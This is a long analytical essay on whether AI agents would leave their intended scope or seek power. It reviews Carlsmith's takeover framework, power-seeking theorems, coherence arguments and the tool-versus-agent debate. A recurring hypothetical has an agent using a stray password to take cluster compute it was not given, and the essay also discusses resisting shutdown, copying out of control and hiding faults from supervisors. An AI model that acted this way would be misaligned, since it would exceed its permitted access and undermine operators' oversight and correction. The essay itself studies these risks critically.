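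Claude also worked with a person, rather than alone towards a single final goal. *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* (Häggström, 2026) attributes the result to "judicious and patient prompting" of an unreleased model. In Alpöge's own account, quoted at length in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he had the idea of combining two quite different methods and found the right setting for them, and Claude then "far outpaced" him near the end. A closer test of the argument would give an autonomous agent a hard problem, too little computing power and an unguarded route to more computers.

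The proof provides a real example of the tiny doubt in Bostrom's paperclip story. Williams writes that the proof could be wrong only if all the checking programs had unnoticed bugs at the same time. An AI that cared only about being certain of the proof could still use more computers to search for those bugs.

Yudkowsky instead called the Riemann hypothesis the "obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI", and argued that the methods behind the proof should generalise to anything whose results people can test, including AI research. Williams considers this possible, but thinks the skill may not extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding. Their disagreement bears on P4, the premise that the system can find and carry out an action outside its scope, but an AI can become much better at mathematics without gaining any new reason to take such an action.

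### What the choice depends on

The AI in the Riemann example has only one goal, and if it fails, it loses only the proof. In *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes what else could affect an AI's choice to leave its scope. His main case is an AI trying to take over the world, but he says the framework also covers lesser acts, such as an AI interfering with a shutdown or copying itself out of its makers' control.

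In this framework, the AI must first be able to make plans and choose between them, and its behaviour must actually come from that planning. A language model might be able to write an excellent plan without using that kind of planning to choose its words. The AI must also stick to a plan long enough to complete it. Finally, it must consider takeover as one of its options, which a person sent to fetch coffee, for example, does not usually do.

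The AI must also care about causing some outcome in the world, and that outcome must be far enough in the future for a takeover to help. If someone wants coffee within five minutes, a takeover that takes longer than that is useless. Carlsmith considers this requirement a weak point in the classic argument for catastrophe, which often assumes that an AI will care about the entire future. Training an AI to make money over the next year would not obviously make it care about that.

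An AI that meets all these conditions still has to prefer takeover to its "best benign alternative", meaning the best plan that does not involve taking over. Carlsmith lists five influences on this choice:

- how much the AI values the best benign alternative
- how much it values the situation after a successful takeover
- how much it dislikes what it would have to do along the way
- how likely it thinks it is to succeed
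- how much it dislikes a failed attempt

The Riemann example fits this framework if getting outside computers takes the place of takeover. The benign alternative is worth 0.60, success in getting the computers is worth 0.80, and the chance of success is 1 − *d*. The example gives no weight to the other two influences. But suppose the AI values a failed attempt at −1 instead of 0, perhaps because its operators would retrain it to work against something it cares about. Leaving is then the better choice only if *d* is below about 0.11, compared with 0.25 before. If the AI also dislikes breaking into computers, and this lowers the value of success by 0.1, the threshold falls to about 0.06. If it lowers the value by 0.2 or more, leaving is never the better choice. A fairly mild reluctance can therefore keep an AI in its scope when the gain from leaving is modest.

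### The assumption that takeover is easy

Carlsmith argues that the classic argument, which he finds in Bostrom's 2014 book and much of Yudkowsky's writing, avoids these complications by assuming that some AIs could take over the world very easily. If success is almost certain, the AI's dislike of failure hardly matters. If there are very many ways to succeed, at least one will probably avoid whatever the AI is unwilling to do. For example, an AI with a firm rule against lying might find a way to mislead people without doing anything it classes as lying. And if the AI gives up almost nothing by taking over, even a trivial benefit, such as being able to check a paperclip one more time, can justify it.

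Without that assumption, it is much harder to predict what an AI would do. If an AI wants one paperclip, even a 1% chance that someone will destroy the paperclip in response makes a takeover attempt much less attractive. The kind of takeover available also matters. Someone who would gladly accept a peaceful, flourishing kingdom might not want it if the only way to get it were a nuclear war. Carlsmith agrees that if an AI could take over easily and in many ways, the situation would be extremely scary. But he thinks weaker AIs deserve attention too, partly because they could help people make later systems safe.

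His objection is weaker against breakout than against takeover. No AI today can easily take over the world, but a password left where an agent can find it can make leaving the scope very easy. In the sales report example, logging in to the computing cluster takes seconds, and the agent may see little chance that anyone will notice. Much of P2 can therefore be true of ordinary agents even if the classic argument is wrong about powerful ones.

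One commenter on Carlsmith's post argued that takeover could be a bad choice even if it were easy. An AI that wanted paperclips could sell its services and lawfully buy a huge number of them, without fighting the people and other AIs who would resist a takeover. The commenter added that humans also live among others who don't share their values, yet they attempt violent takeovers much less often than the classic argument implies. Another commenter, more pessimistic than Carlsmith, expected an AI's values to overlap so little with people's that it would find the benign options almost worthless.

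The comparison with humans is only partly reassuring, because people trade partly because no one is powerful enough to defeat everyone else. To trade lawfully, an AI also needs something of its own to sell. An agent working for a company has no wages to spend on extra computers, so the lawful way to get them is usually to ask its employer, who may refuse.

### From useful to catastrophic

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that Bostrom's statement of instrumental convergence moves too quickly from what would help an agent to what the agent will do. David Thorstad, a philosopher, separates three claims:

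- Goal Realization: Some things would increase the chance of achieving a wide range of goals in a wide range of situations.
- Goal Pursuit: A wide range of intelligent agents are likely to pursue those things.
- Catastrophic Goal Pursuit: They are likely to pursue them to such a degree that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future.

Thorstad illustrates the gap between the first two claims with money. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he says he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. The gap between the second and third claims is even wider. Most people pursue some money, few would rob a bank for it, and very few seek power over the whole world. Thorstad thinks most people would find world domination unappealing even if they could have it.

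Omohundro's chess robot robs banks because it has only one goal, and nothing in that goal counts against robbery. Thorstad has many goals, several of which count against robbing banks. The two writers largely agree that having such goals makes the difference, since Omohundro's own remedy is to give AI systems cooperative goals, backed by laws and enforcement. They disagree about what to expect if engineers try this and do it imperfectly.

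Defenders of the argument reply to Thorstad's example that an AI may lack his scruples. Its makers might reward the wrong thing, or it might learn a goal in training that makes it behave badly in other settings. Thorstad quotes Russell's example of an AI that has to cure cancer as quickly as possible and gives every living person tumours to test treatments on them. He also describes a real system that learned to open chests with keys but, in places with many keys, collected the keys and ignored the chests. Such faults may be hard to detect, particularly if an AI has a reason to hide them.

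Thorstad accepts that faults like these will occur, but he denies that they will be large enough. An AI that cares slightly too much about people drinking green tea is misaligned but not dangerous. To cause a catastrophe, an AI would have to care far too little about people losing control, or care so much about something else that it outweighed everything they would lose. Thorstad argues that because language models understand a lot about morality, they are less likely to have such extreme faults than simple systems with a single hard-coded goal. When he asked GPT-4o whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up cancer research, it refused and gave the right moral reasons.

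That exchange is good evidence that the model understood the limit, but weaker evidence that the limit was part of its objective, as with Russell's coffee example. Still, defenders of the catastrophic claim need an argument that the faults will be extreme, and examples of simple systems that collect too many keys do not provide one. Some researchers have tried to provide one with mathematical theorems about power-seeking, which Thorstad also disputes.

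The breakout argument requires a much weaker claim than Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. P2 is close to Goal Realization, but adds that the useful thing lies outside the scope and is worth the risk. To conclude that a system will break out, we also need a modest form of Goal Pursuit, in which the agent sometimes takes what would help it. Thorstad's scruples would stop him from robbing a bank, but he admits that he might "bend these scruples from time to time". Using a password that someone left in a settings file would be a similarly small transgression for the agent with the sales report.

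## What the mathematical results on power-seeking prove

P2 is the premise that most objectives are best served outside the scope, but the case for it so far rests on individual examples, such as chess robots and paperclips. Since 2015, several researchers have tried to prove something like P2 mathematically. They had to define power and find a way to count objectives, and most of the disagreement has come from the counting.

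### States, rewards and power

Most of the theorems use Markov decision processes, a standard model of an agent that acts step by step. The model has a set of states the world can be in, and a set of actions that move the world from one state to another, sometimes with random results. A reward function gives each state a number, which is the reward the agent receives whenever it is in that state. A discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. If γ is 0.9, a reward of 10 two steps away counts as 10 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 8.1. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy has the highest expected total of discounted rewards.

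Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, define the power of a state as how well an agent could do from there, averaged over many possible reward functions:

power(*s*) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average of [*V*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)]

Here *V*(*s*) is the total reward an optimal policy collects starting from state *s*, and *R*(*s*) is the reward for *s* itself. The formula subtracts *R*(*s*) because the agent cannot change where it already is. The factor in front keeps the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

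Suppose the reward for each state is a random number between 0 and 1. A state the agent can never leave has a power of 1/2, the average of one such number. A state that leads to a choice between two states it can never leave has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers. If there are 100 such states to choose from, the power is 100/101. Power in this sense is the value of having options, and an agent can have a lot of it without controlling anyone.

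### Counting reward functions

There are infinitely many reward functions, so "most" needs a definition. Turner and colleagues start from one reward function and consider every way of reassigning its numbers to the states. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, illustrate this with a simplified Pac-Man game that ends when a ghost kills the player or when the player eats a cherry or an apple. If the rewards for these three endings are 10, 5 and 0, there are six ways to assign them. A fruit gets the 10 in four of the six, so staying alive is best under most assignments. The same is true for any three different numbers.

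The theorem generalises this. Suppose an agent must go left or right and cannot come back, and the right side contains a copy of the left. Each state on the left then matches one on the right, and the agent can do the same things among the matched states. If a reward function makes left strictly better, swapping the rewards of the matched states makes right strictly better. Every reward function that favours left therefore has a partner that favours right, so right is optimal for at least as many relabellings as left.

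Turner and colleagues also proved a version for agents that maximise their average reward over an unlimited future. These agents tend not to settle permanently in any particular state if they could settle in others. Models usually represent shutdown as a single state with no way out, so under most relabellings an optimal agent avoids shutdown.

However, the action that gives an agent more power is not always the better choice. Turner and colleagues describe an environment in which one action keeps three end states within reach, while another leads more directly to two of them. With random rewards, the first action gives more power (3/4 compared with 2/3), but the second is optimal two times out of three because it avoids a detour to the two states it can reach. Similarly, an agent that already has what it needs inside its scope may have no use for the extra options outside.

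### Three end states inside, 97 outside

We can apply the counting to scope by imagining an agent whose work can end in 100 states, 3 inside its scope and 97 outside. If we assign rewards at random, with no ties, each state is equally likely to get the highest reward, so the best state is outside the scope 97% of the time.

This assumes that leaving carries no risk. Suppose instead that operators catch the agent with probability *d* if it leaves, and that it gets no reward if caught. If rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, leaving is the better choice only when all three inside rewards are lower than (1 − *d*) times the best outside reward. The probability of this is 0.97 × (1 − *d*)³, which is 71% when *d* is 0.10, 41% when it is 0.25, and 12% when it is 0.50. So even when rewards are assigned at random, a moderate risk of detection makes staying the better choice for most objectives.

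The result also depends on how we divide the world into states. Suppose the agent could save its report under any of a thousand file names, and we count each name as a separate state. The 3 inside states become 3,000, and the probability that the best state is outside falls from 97% to about 3%, even though neither the agent nor its opportunities have changed. The 97% figure is informative only if the 100 states differ in ways that an objective might plausibly depend on.

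### What training does to the odds

Engineers deliberately reward a system for finishing reports on the server it was given, and they usually penalise it if they see it break into something. Suppose this makes each inside state 100 times as likely as each outside state to be the one the agent values most. The probability that the agent most values an outside state is then 97/(97 + 3 × 100), or about 24%. If each inside state is 10,000 times as likely, the probability is about 0.3%. We can't tell from the counting argument which figure is closer to the truth.

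Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but add that it may be hard to find one that does not encourage harmful power-seeking. They also say their results do not prove that superintelligent AI would seek power. Thorstad (2024) objects in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* that theorems that assume so little about designers show at most that designers should use some judgment.

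Two later papers try to bring the theorems closer to real training. One, by Turner and Tadepalli, drops the assumption that agents act optimally and requires only that the process producing an agent's behaviour be "retargetable". This means roughly that changing the inputs to the process, such as the rewards used in training, can redirect the behaviour from one kind of outcome to another. If each input that leads to a smaller set of outcomes has *n* distinct variants that lead to a larger set, then at least *n* times as many inputs lead to the larger set.

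Turner and Tadepalli discuss Montezuma's Revenge, a video game in which players explore a temple full of traps. DQN, an older training method, explores so poorly that its agents never leave the first room, whatever items the designers reward. Go-Explore, a newer method, explores well enough that changing the rewards could plausibly change where the agent goes. Turner and Tadepalli expect better training methods to be more retargetable, and so to produce stronger tendencies toward power. This is a plausible reason why weak systems might behave well for a while. But engineers choose the rewards, and a more retargetable method is also easier for them to steer toward good outcomes.

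*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) addresses training more directly. It starts from the premise that many different goals would produce the same behaviour in training. In the game CoinRun, for example, researchers trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the end, so the goal of getting the coin and the goal of reaching the end both fitted its training. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end of the level.

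Krakovna and Kramar then consider an agent in a new situation, where it can either shut down or do something else. Training never visited any of the states it can now reach, so we can swap their rewards without changing how the agent behaved in training. The agent can collect the reward for shutdown only once, but it can return to some other states repeatedly. If shutdown is the best choice under a goal, swapping its reward with the reward for one of those states makes avoiding shutdown better. With *n* such states, avoiding shutdown is better under at least *n* of every *n* + 1 goals, which is 90% when *n* is 9.

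This is the strongest formal reply to the objection about random rewards, because it lets training determine the agent's goal in every situation that training covers. It still assumes that the agent learns a goal, and that this goal is drawn at random from those that fit the training. Real training seems more selective. The CoinRun agent kept doing something very similar to what had worked before, rather than acquiring arbitrary preferences about places it had never seen.

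The theorem also applies less well to breakout than to shutdown. Krakovna and Kramar assume that the agent cannot return to any state it encountered in training, but an agent deciding whether to leave its scope can usually continue with familiar work. They also assume that training never included shutdown, so the proof would not apply as it stands to an agent trained to accept being switched off.

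### Thorstad's three challenges

In his later paper on instrumental convergence, Thorstad raises three challenges to the theorem of Turner and colleagues, one of which he calls premise shifting. The theorem concerns keeping options open and avoiding shutdown, but the argument for catastrophe depends on agents that would disempower humanity. Turner and colleagues connect the two by conjecturing that optimal agents will tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. Thorstad points out that an agent could want power in their sense to benefit humanity, save the whales or drink green tea.

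This criticism is correct for the theorem's use in arguments about extinction. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022), a doctoral thesis that includes the theorem, predicts that most possible formal objectives would give a highly intelligent AI an incentive to take over the world, which is much more than the theorem establishes. But the breakout argument needs only a weaker claim. An agent that prevents its operators from switching it off has already left its intended scope, even if its only goal is to save whales.

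The challenge of threat durability is that the danger might be easy to remove. Thorstad imagines replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that an agent can move between freely but never leave. Each state is a harmless internal process, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do elsewhere, and by the theorem most reward functions favour entering it. If we added 900 Dreamland states to the 100 in the scope example, the best state would be in Dreamland 90% of the time.

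If defenders of the theorem accept that agents would enter Dreamland, engineers have a simple safety measure. If they reply that a clever agent would see that Dreamland's states are all much the same, they can no longer infer that the agent avoids shutdown merely because shutdown is one state among many.

A defender should choose the second option and stop treating all states alike. Computers, money and laboratories help with many different projects, while counting sheep helps with hardly any, so an agent with a project has a reason to prefer the outside world to Dreamland. The variety outside the scope is real, unlike that of the thousand file names. This reply preserves the intuition behind P2, but the conclusion now depends on a claim about what agents are likely to want, not just on the number of states.

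Thorstad's remaining challenge is that relabelling is "motivationally inert". An agent acts on the values it has, and how it would act if they were rearranged has no effect on what it does. In his example, Thorstad can help an old lady across the street, which he values at 1, or rob her, which he values at −100. Swapping the values would make him a robber, but that doesn't show he could easily have been one. Adding blackmail and murder to his options increases the number of relabellings that favour crime without making him any more likely to commit a crime.

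Turner and Tadepalli's version offers a partial answer, because it relabels the inputs to training instead of the values of a finished agent. An engineer who had chosen different rewards might have produced a different agent. Krakovna and Kramar's version offers another, because it concerns goals that were equally consistent with training. Both replies show that some alternatives are realistic, but neither shows that they are all equally likely, as the percentages require. Thorstad is confident about his own case because he knows a lot about how people turn out. Engineers know much less about how AI systems turn out, so his analogy does not show that a bad set of values is improbable in a machine.

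### Taking resources from places that don't matter

An older result does not assume random rewards. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, a 2015 paper by Benson-Tilsen and Soares from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, models a universe divided into regions. An agent assigns a value to what happens in each region and adds these values up. At each step it divides its resources among the regions and acts in them, and the resources it spends may yield more for later. As Thorstad summarises the result, the agent does not mind draining resources from a region it is indifferent to, and strictly prefers to drain any region if it expects the resources to produce more value elsewhere.

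This is close to how breakout works in the sales report example, where the agent's objective gives no weight to other teams' use of the cluster. An objective that is neither strange nor random can lead to breakout by omitting something.

But the conclusion follows almost directly from that omission. Thorstad argues that the model adds little to familiar points about trading one value against another, and he is largely right. If the objective gave enough weight to the other teams' work, the agent's best action in the same model would be to leave the cluster alone. The result therefore supports P2 for objectives that already satisfy P3, the premise that the objective does not rule such actions out. It does not show how often trained systems have such objectives.

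### Which choices random desires favour

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Dmitri Gallow asks what we could predict about a rational agent if we knew nothing about its desires. He treats the desires as a random sample and works out which choices they tend to favour. Between two acts with fixed consequences, random desires are equally likely to favour either one. So there is no general reason to expect an AI to leave its intended scope if no further choices follow.

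Gallow does find that agents tend to favour choices that leave less to chance, preserve their present desires, and give them more choices later. He finds no bias toward the other goals on Bostrom's list, such as acquiring resources. Southan, Ward and Semler dispute the bias toward preserving desires in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, arguing that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals.

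Two of Gallow's biases have opposite implications for breakout. Logging in to the cluster may open up further choices, which favours breaking out. But it may also set off an alarm, so it leaves more to chance than carrying on with the rewrite, which favours staying in scope. Gallow also argues that disempowering people might close off options, because it would leave fewer agents to interact with.

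### When options can be ranked by power

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), the philosopher Christian Tarsney defends a modest version of the thesis. He assumes that an agent maximises expected utility and that a random process generates its utility function. The process favours no outcome in advance, excludes no utility function, and almost never produces an agent that is indifferent between all outcomes. He describes each option by the set of probability distributions over outcomes that the agent could bring about after choosing it, and defines four ways in which option A can give more power than option B.

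| Kind of power | When A gives more power than B | What a random agent does |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | A allows everything B allows, and something more | More likely to choose A |
| Interiority | From anything B allows, A lets the agent shift the odds a little in every direction | Chooses A with probability 1 |
| Permuted inclusion | A would include B if some outcomes in B traded places | At least as likely to choose A |
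| Permuted interiority | A would surpass B in every direction if some outcomes in B traded places | More likely to choose A |

Survival usually gives more power than destruction in the sense of inclusion, since an agent that survives can still choose to do nothing. Money, energy and computing time come close to giving power in the sense of interiority if they help whatever the goal is. In that case an agent would even accept a small enough risk to get them. Gallow objects that if we define power as an ability with no drawbacks, its usefulness becomes true by definition and uninteresting. Tarsney agrees that the first two results are elementary, but thinks they still explain why survival and information are so widely useful.

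Real options are rarely this easy to compare. Tarsney proved that no ranking of all options by power can predict the choices of random agents in this way. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. Option A lets the agent rule out one outcome and makes the other nine equally likely. Option B lets it pick one outcome and raise its probability to 1/4, with the other nine at 1/12 each. An agent that is easy to please, valuing one outcome at 0 and the rest at 1, gets an expected value of 1 from A and about 0.92 from B. An agent that is hard to please, valuing one outcome at 1 and the rest at 0, gets about 0.11 from A and 0.25 from B. Neither option is more powerful for both agents, so we can't predict the choice without knowing something about what the agent wants.

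Suppose an agent finds a stray password to a cluster outside its scope. If nobody monitors the cluster, an agent that logs in can still do everything it could do before and can also use the cluster, so leaving its scope gives it more power in the sense of inclusion. If logging in might trigger an alarm that ends the job, the agent can no longer be sure of delivering the forty-minute report, so the two options can't be ranked by inclusion. Monitoring therefore removes the guarantee that leaving is at least as good, whether or not it deters any particular agent.

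Tarsney makes an exception for agents with a good chance of near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Nearly every agent would find such power attractive unless it already expected to do very well or would have to give up a great deal to get it. He expects the thesis to predict much less in a world of many competing agents, where even the strongest has no realistic chance of such power.

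### From counting objectives to training them

If P2 means that most objectives favour leaving when we give every relabelling equal weight, the theorems support it wherever leaving opens up a larger and truly varied set of outcomes at little risk. But the breakout argument needs P2 to hold for the objectives that training produces. Showing this means weighting each objective by how likely training is to produce it, and none of the theorems gives those weights.

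Researchers disagree about how training would affect power-seeking. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) argues that training would reinforce goals that motivate it. A system with such goals would behave well as long as it expected its supervisors to penalise bad behaviour, and the high rewards it earned would strengthen those goals. Carlsmith's report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) raises the possibility that training systems not to seek power isn't very hard if people actively try. Carlsmith still expects systems that plan in pursuit of faulty objectives to seek power by default.

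The probability of power-seeking does not have to be high to matter. Tarsney notes that a 50% chance of it in the first superintelligent AI would be more than enough to worry about. An ordinary agent that runs thousands of jobs a day could break out frequently even if the chance per job were much smaller.

Researchers could test whether the counting predicts anything about trained agents by training many agents with different rewards, then giving each one a new task with three possible end states inside its scope and three outside. If the agents' goals were random with respect to these states, about half of them would leave their scope. The researchers could then raise the number of outside states to 30 without making any of them more useful for the task. If goals were random, about 91% of agents would now leave. If the share that leaves hardly changes, the number of outside options is a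 poor guide to what trained agents do.

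## Whether a capable AI would act as a rational maximiser

In the sales report example, the time saved by using the cluster is a reason to expect a login only if the agent chooses its actions by how much time they save. P1 is the premise that it does. Without P1, the theorems about power describe opportunities that a system might never take.

Defenders of P1 argue that an agent that doesn't maximise expected utility will do worse by its own standards, so a capable agent will maximise it. An action's expected utility is the sum of the values of its possible results, each weighted by its probability. They also argue that training and markets favour systems that reach goals, whether or not anyone set out to build a maximiser.

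### The money pump

Suppose an agent has 30 credits and rents one of three servers, A, B or C. It prefers A to B because A is faster, B to C because B has more memory, and C to A because C crashes less often. It will pay one credit to switch to a server it prefers. It starts with C, pays a credit to move to B, pays another to move to A, and pays a third to move back to C. It now has the server it started with and three fewer credits. If someone keeps offering the same trades, it will have no credits left after ten rounds.

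Philosophers call this a money pump. The agent loses by its own standards, because it would rather have server C and 30 credits than server C and none. An agent that ranked the servers A, B, C would pay at most twice. Coherence arguments generalise from such cases to the claim that, for any agent with inconsistent preferences, some series of choices will lead it to give something up for nothing.

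The money pump works only if someone offers the trades in the right order and the agent doesn't see where they lead. An agent that recognised the pattern could refuse the first trade and keep its circular preferences. The philosopher Adam Bales argued in a 2023 paper that the money-pump argument does not show that advanced AI will act as if maximising expected utility, even if we expect such systems to avoid exploitation. This seems right, because an agent can have a reason to avoid a particular loss without having a reason to rank everything consistently.

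### Four axioms and a theorem

Coherence arguments usually rely on a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s. It applies to an agent whose preferences between lotteries (sets of possible outcomes with a probability for each) satisfy four axioms.

- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if it likes L at least as much as M, and M at least as much as N, it likes L at least as much as N.
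- Continuity: if it prefers L to M and M to N, there is some mixture of L and N that it likes exactly as much as M.
- Independence: if it prefers L to M, it also prefers a chance of L to the same chance of M, when the alternative is the same in both cases.

If all four hold, we can give every outcome a number, its utility, such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. The numbers are fixed except for the choice of a zero point and a unit.

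Suppose an agent assigns a utility of 1 to a three-minute report and 0 to a two-hour report. If it is indifferent between a certain forty-minute report and a gamble with a 95% chance of three minutes and a 5% chance of two hours, the forty-minute report has a utility of 0.95. If an alarm would make the report take two hours, this agent logs in to the cluster only when the chance of an alarm is below 5%. An agent that cared only about the average number of minutes would log in at any chance below about 32%. Both agents maximise expected utility perfectly, so the theorem doesn't determine how much risk a maximiser will take.

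It also leaves open whether any real system satisfies the axioms. Coherence arguments have to show this separately for each axiom, and the money pump does so, at best, for transitivity. Continuity is harder to defend. An agent might prefer a report in 39 minutes to one in 40, but refuse any gamble with even a tiny chance of leaving its scope. It would then choose a certain 40-minute report over any gamble between a 39-minute report and a breakout. This violates continuity, but it is hard to see how anyone would pump money out of the agent. Its real difficulty is that nearly every action carries some small chance of going wrong, so it might never do anything.

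### A utility function for anything

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, raised a more basic problem in 2018. Any behaviour maximises some utility function if the function can range over entire histories of the world. The function can assign 1 to the history in which the agent does exactly what it in fact does, and 0 to every other history. By this standard, a robot that only twitches is a perfect maximiser. So is an agent that rewrites slow code all day and ignores the password, or one that logs in at once. Knowing that a system is a maximiser in this sense therefore doesn't help us predict what it will do.

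The same reinterpretation works for the agent with the three servers, which may simply value switching. We can call its trades a mistake only if we already assume that it cares about servers and credits and not about switching.

Defenders can reply that they have in mind a less contrived utility function, one that depends on something fairly simple in the world, such as minutes or money, and not on how the agent gets it. An agent with that function would have a reason to use the cluster. But this is an extra assumption about the system's goals, and it doesn't follow from any coherence theorem. Shah treated whether people will build goal-directed systems as a separate question, with its own arguments.

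### Agents that leave some preferences open

Of the axioms, critics have attacked completeness most successfully. An agent might care about both fast reports and tidy code but have no fixed rate for trading one against the other. It might then have no preference between a 40-minute report with messy code and a 60-minute report with tidy code. This differs from indifference, because an indifferent agent would prefer the messy version if it took 39 minutes instead, while this agent would still have no preference.

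Such an agent could trade the 39-minute version for the tidy one, and then the tidy one for the 40-minute version, losing a minute for nothing. The philosopher Elliott Thornley pointed out in 2023 that it can prevent this by never choosing an option worse than one it turned down earlier. Under this rule, the agent refuses the second trade and keeps the tidy code. It avoids the loss even though no single utility function represents its preferences. Thornley concluded that the theorems people cite do not show that every agent must maximise expected utility or suffer avoidable losses.

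John Wentworth and David Lorell replied that an agent with gaps in its preferences could often do better by committing in advance to fill them. They have a point. After giving up the 39-minute version, the agent acts as if tidy code were better than forty minutes, and a long enough series of such trades might leave few gaps. How many gaps would be filled depends on which choices the agent faces.

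Gaps in an agent's preferences could also make it less likely to resist shutdown. Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2025), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, propose training agents to have preferences only between runs of the same length. Such an agent would try to do well whether a run lasted ten steps or twenty, but would have no preference between the two lengths. It would then have no reason to give up anything to keep itself switched on. The simple agents they trained in small grid worlds learned to pursue rewards effectively at each length and to choose between lengths at random.

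For the agent with the sales report, the helpful gap in its preferences would be between a three-minute report that breaks the rules and a forty-minute report that keeps them. Saving thirty-seven minutes would then no longer be a reason to log in, but the gap wouldn't give the agent a reason to stay out, so designers would do better to give it an actual preference for keeping the rules.

### Goals without maximising

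A system can pursue a goal without being a strict maximiser. Katja Grace, the founder of AI Impacts, argues in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022) that economic pressure or training may produce a kind of goal-directedness that doesn't make a system want to control everything. Because exact maximisation takes more computation than any physical system can do, Grace calls all real goal-seekers "pseudo-agents" and places them on a range. A thermostat is at one end, and a system that buys research and builds a mining empire to keep one room at 68 degrees is far along the range.

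Useful machines might be more like a thermostat than a rational maximiser. Grace imagines one built from a huge number of rules of the form "if the body is in the hallway, move north". It could tidy a house reliably. But because it doesn't search for ways to keep the house tidy, we shouldn't expect it to find strange new ones, such as locking out the children.

A system further along the range might notice and repair its own inconsistencies until it became a maximiser. Grace gives an example in which the repair fails. A creature prefers apples to bananas, likes bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. It notices that it sometimes treats oranges as better than pears and sometimes as worse, so it decides to value them equally. It still prefers apples to bananas, bananas to pears, and pears to apples. Grace guesses that most repairs would help more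 than this one. Even so, the pressure toward coherence is finite, and nobody has measured how quickly it would make a given system dangerous.

Grace also doubts that buyers want maximisers. Employers often prefer staff who predictably follow the rules to those who help the company succeed in unforeseen ways. If maximisers tend to cause damage, customers have a reason to buy milder systems. This argument is persuasive when the customer suffers the damage but weaker when someone else does, and Grace accepts that the market will probably produce AI with more agency than is good for society.

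### Tools that become agents

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, then co-director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested that if acting on goals is the danger, we could build systems that don't act. His example was Google Maps, which works out the best route and displays it but doesn't make the driver follow it. A powerful "tool AI" would do the same for harder questions, calculating which action best serves some purpose, showing people the answer and the reasons, and leaving the decision to them. P1 would be false of such a system, as it is of a program that only forecasts running times.

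Critics replied that tools tend to become agents, partly because human review is slow. If speeding up the sales report takes 200 commands and a person needs thirty seconds to check each one, checking them all takes 100 minutes. Sooner or later the person will let the system run the commands itself. Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, added in the 2016 essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that agents should be more intelligent than tools, because a system that can choose what to compute, which data to gather and which experiments to run will learn faster than one that waits for a person to choose.

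Events have favoured the critics. Companies now sell coding agents that edit files and run commands, using language models that began by answering questions. This development did not depend on a theorem about rationality. Grace similarly explains that agents are appealing because they let people automate deciding what should be done as well as doing it.

A pure tool would not remove the whole problem either. If a hurried employee asked for the fastest way to run the report, the tool might print a list of commands that includes the login, and the employee might paste them in. The system would not have broken out, since a person took the action, but the company would be in the same position as if it had. Karnofsky's proposal is safer only as long as people read and understand the recommendations, which becomes harder as the tool gets better than they are.

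A company that wants a system to finish tasks without supervision wants one that pursues goals competently, but the history does not show that agents are maximisers. It supports the looser reading of P1, in which the agent usually does what serves its objective, and gives little support to the strict reading.

### Could the system question its goal?

Müller and Cannon's view that a richer intelligence would revise its goals is also an objection to P1. Their example is a superintelligent AI with the goal of winning at Go. Like Omohundro's chess robot, it may realise that it can't win if someone turns it off, or that robbing a bank would help, in this case because it could use the money to bribe its opponent. Müller and Cannon ask why its thinking should stop there. If it can think beyond the game and consider bank robbery, it seems arbitrary to assume that it can't also consider whether killing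 people is bad, whether promises matter, and whether winning at Go is worth all this.

In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), the mathematician Olle Häggström answers that the system could have all these thoughts without being moved by them. He distinguishes being able to consider a claim from accepting it. A more intelligent system is less likely to accept that the moon is made of green cheese, because the claim is false. For an agent that cares only about winning at Go, the claim that "killing all humans has negative utility, everything else being equal" is also false, since "everything else" includes the number of games it wins.

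Häggström then asks how a system would decide whether to replace its goal. It can only compare goals by the standard of its present one. A machine that maximises paperclips would therefore consider switching to preserving ecosystems only in terms of which choice leads to more paperclips, and it will almost always keep the goal it has. Häggström gives an exception in which a stronger AI promises to maintain a heap of 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips if the machine changes its goal, and threatens to destroy every paperclip it can find if the machine refuses. The machine then changes its goal because doing so leads to more paperclips.

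This is a good answer to the claim that intelligence by itself corrects bad goals, but it is circular as a defence of P1. Häggström assumes that the machine judges everything, including a new goal, by the goal it already has, and whether a real system would do so is the point in dispute. The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked why a paperclip maximiser couldn't come to see that ecosystems matter more. Häggström replied that if it did, its goal had never been simply to maximise paperclips, but to make them until something worthier came along. Shah's complaint applies to this reply, which protects the theory from counterexamples because we can find a goal to fit whatever the system does.

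Häggström compares a machine that pursues its goal rigidly with a drug addict who robs his mother to pay for the next dose. He grants that people are more flexible about their goals, and attributes this to confusion about what they want. Language models learn from what people write and might well inherit that confusion. If there are moral facts that hold whatever anyone's goals are, a superintelligent system might discover them, and Häggström leaves open whether this would change what it does.

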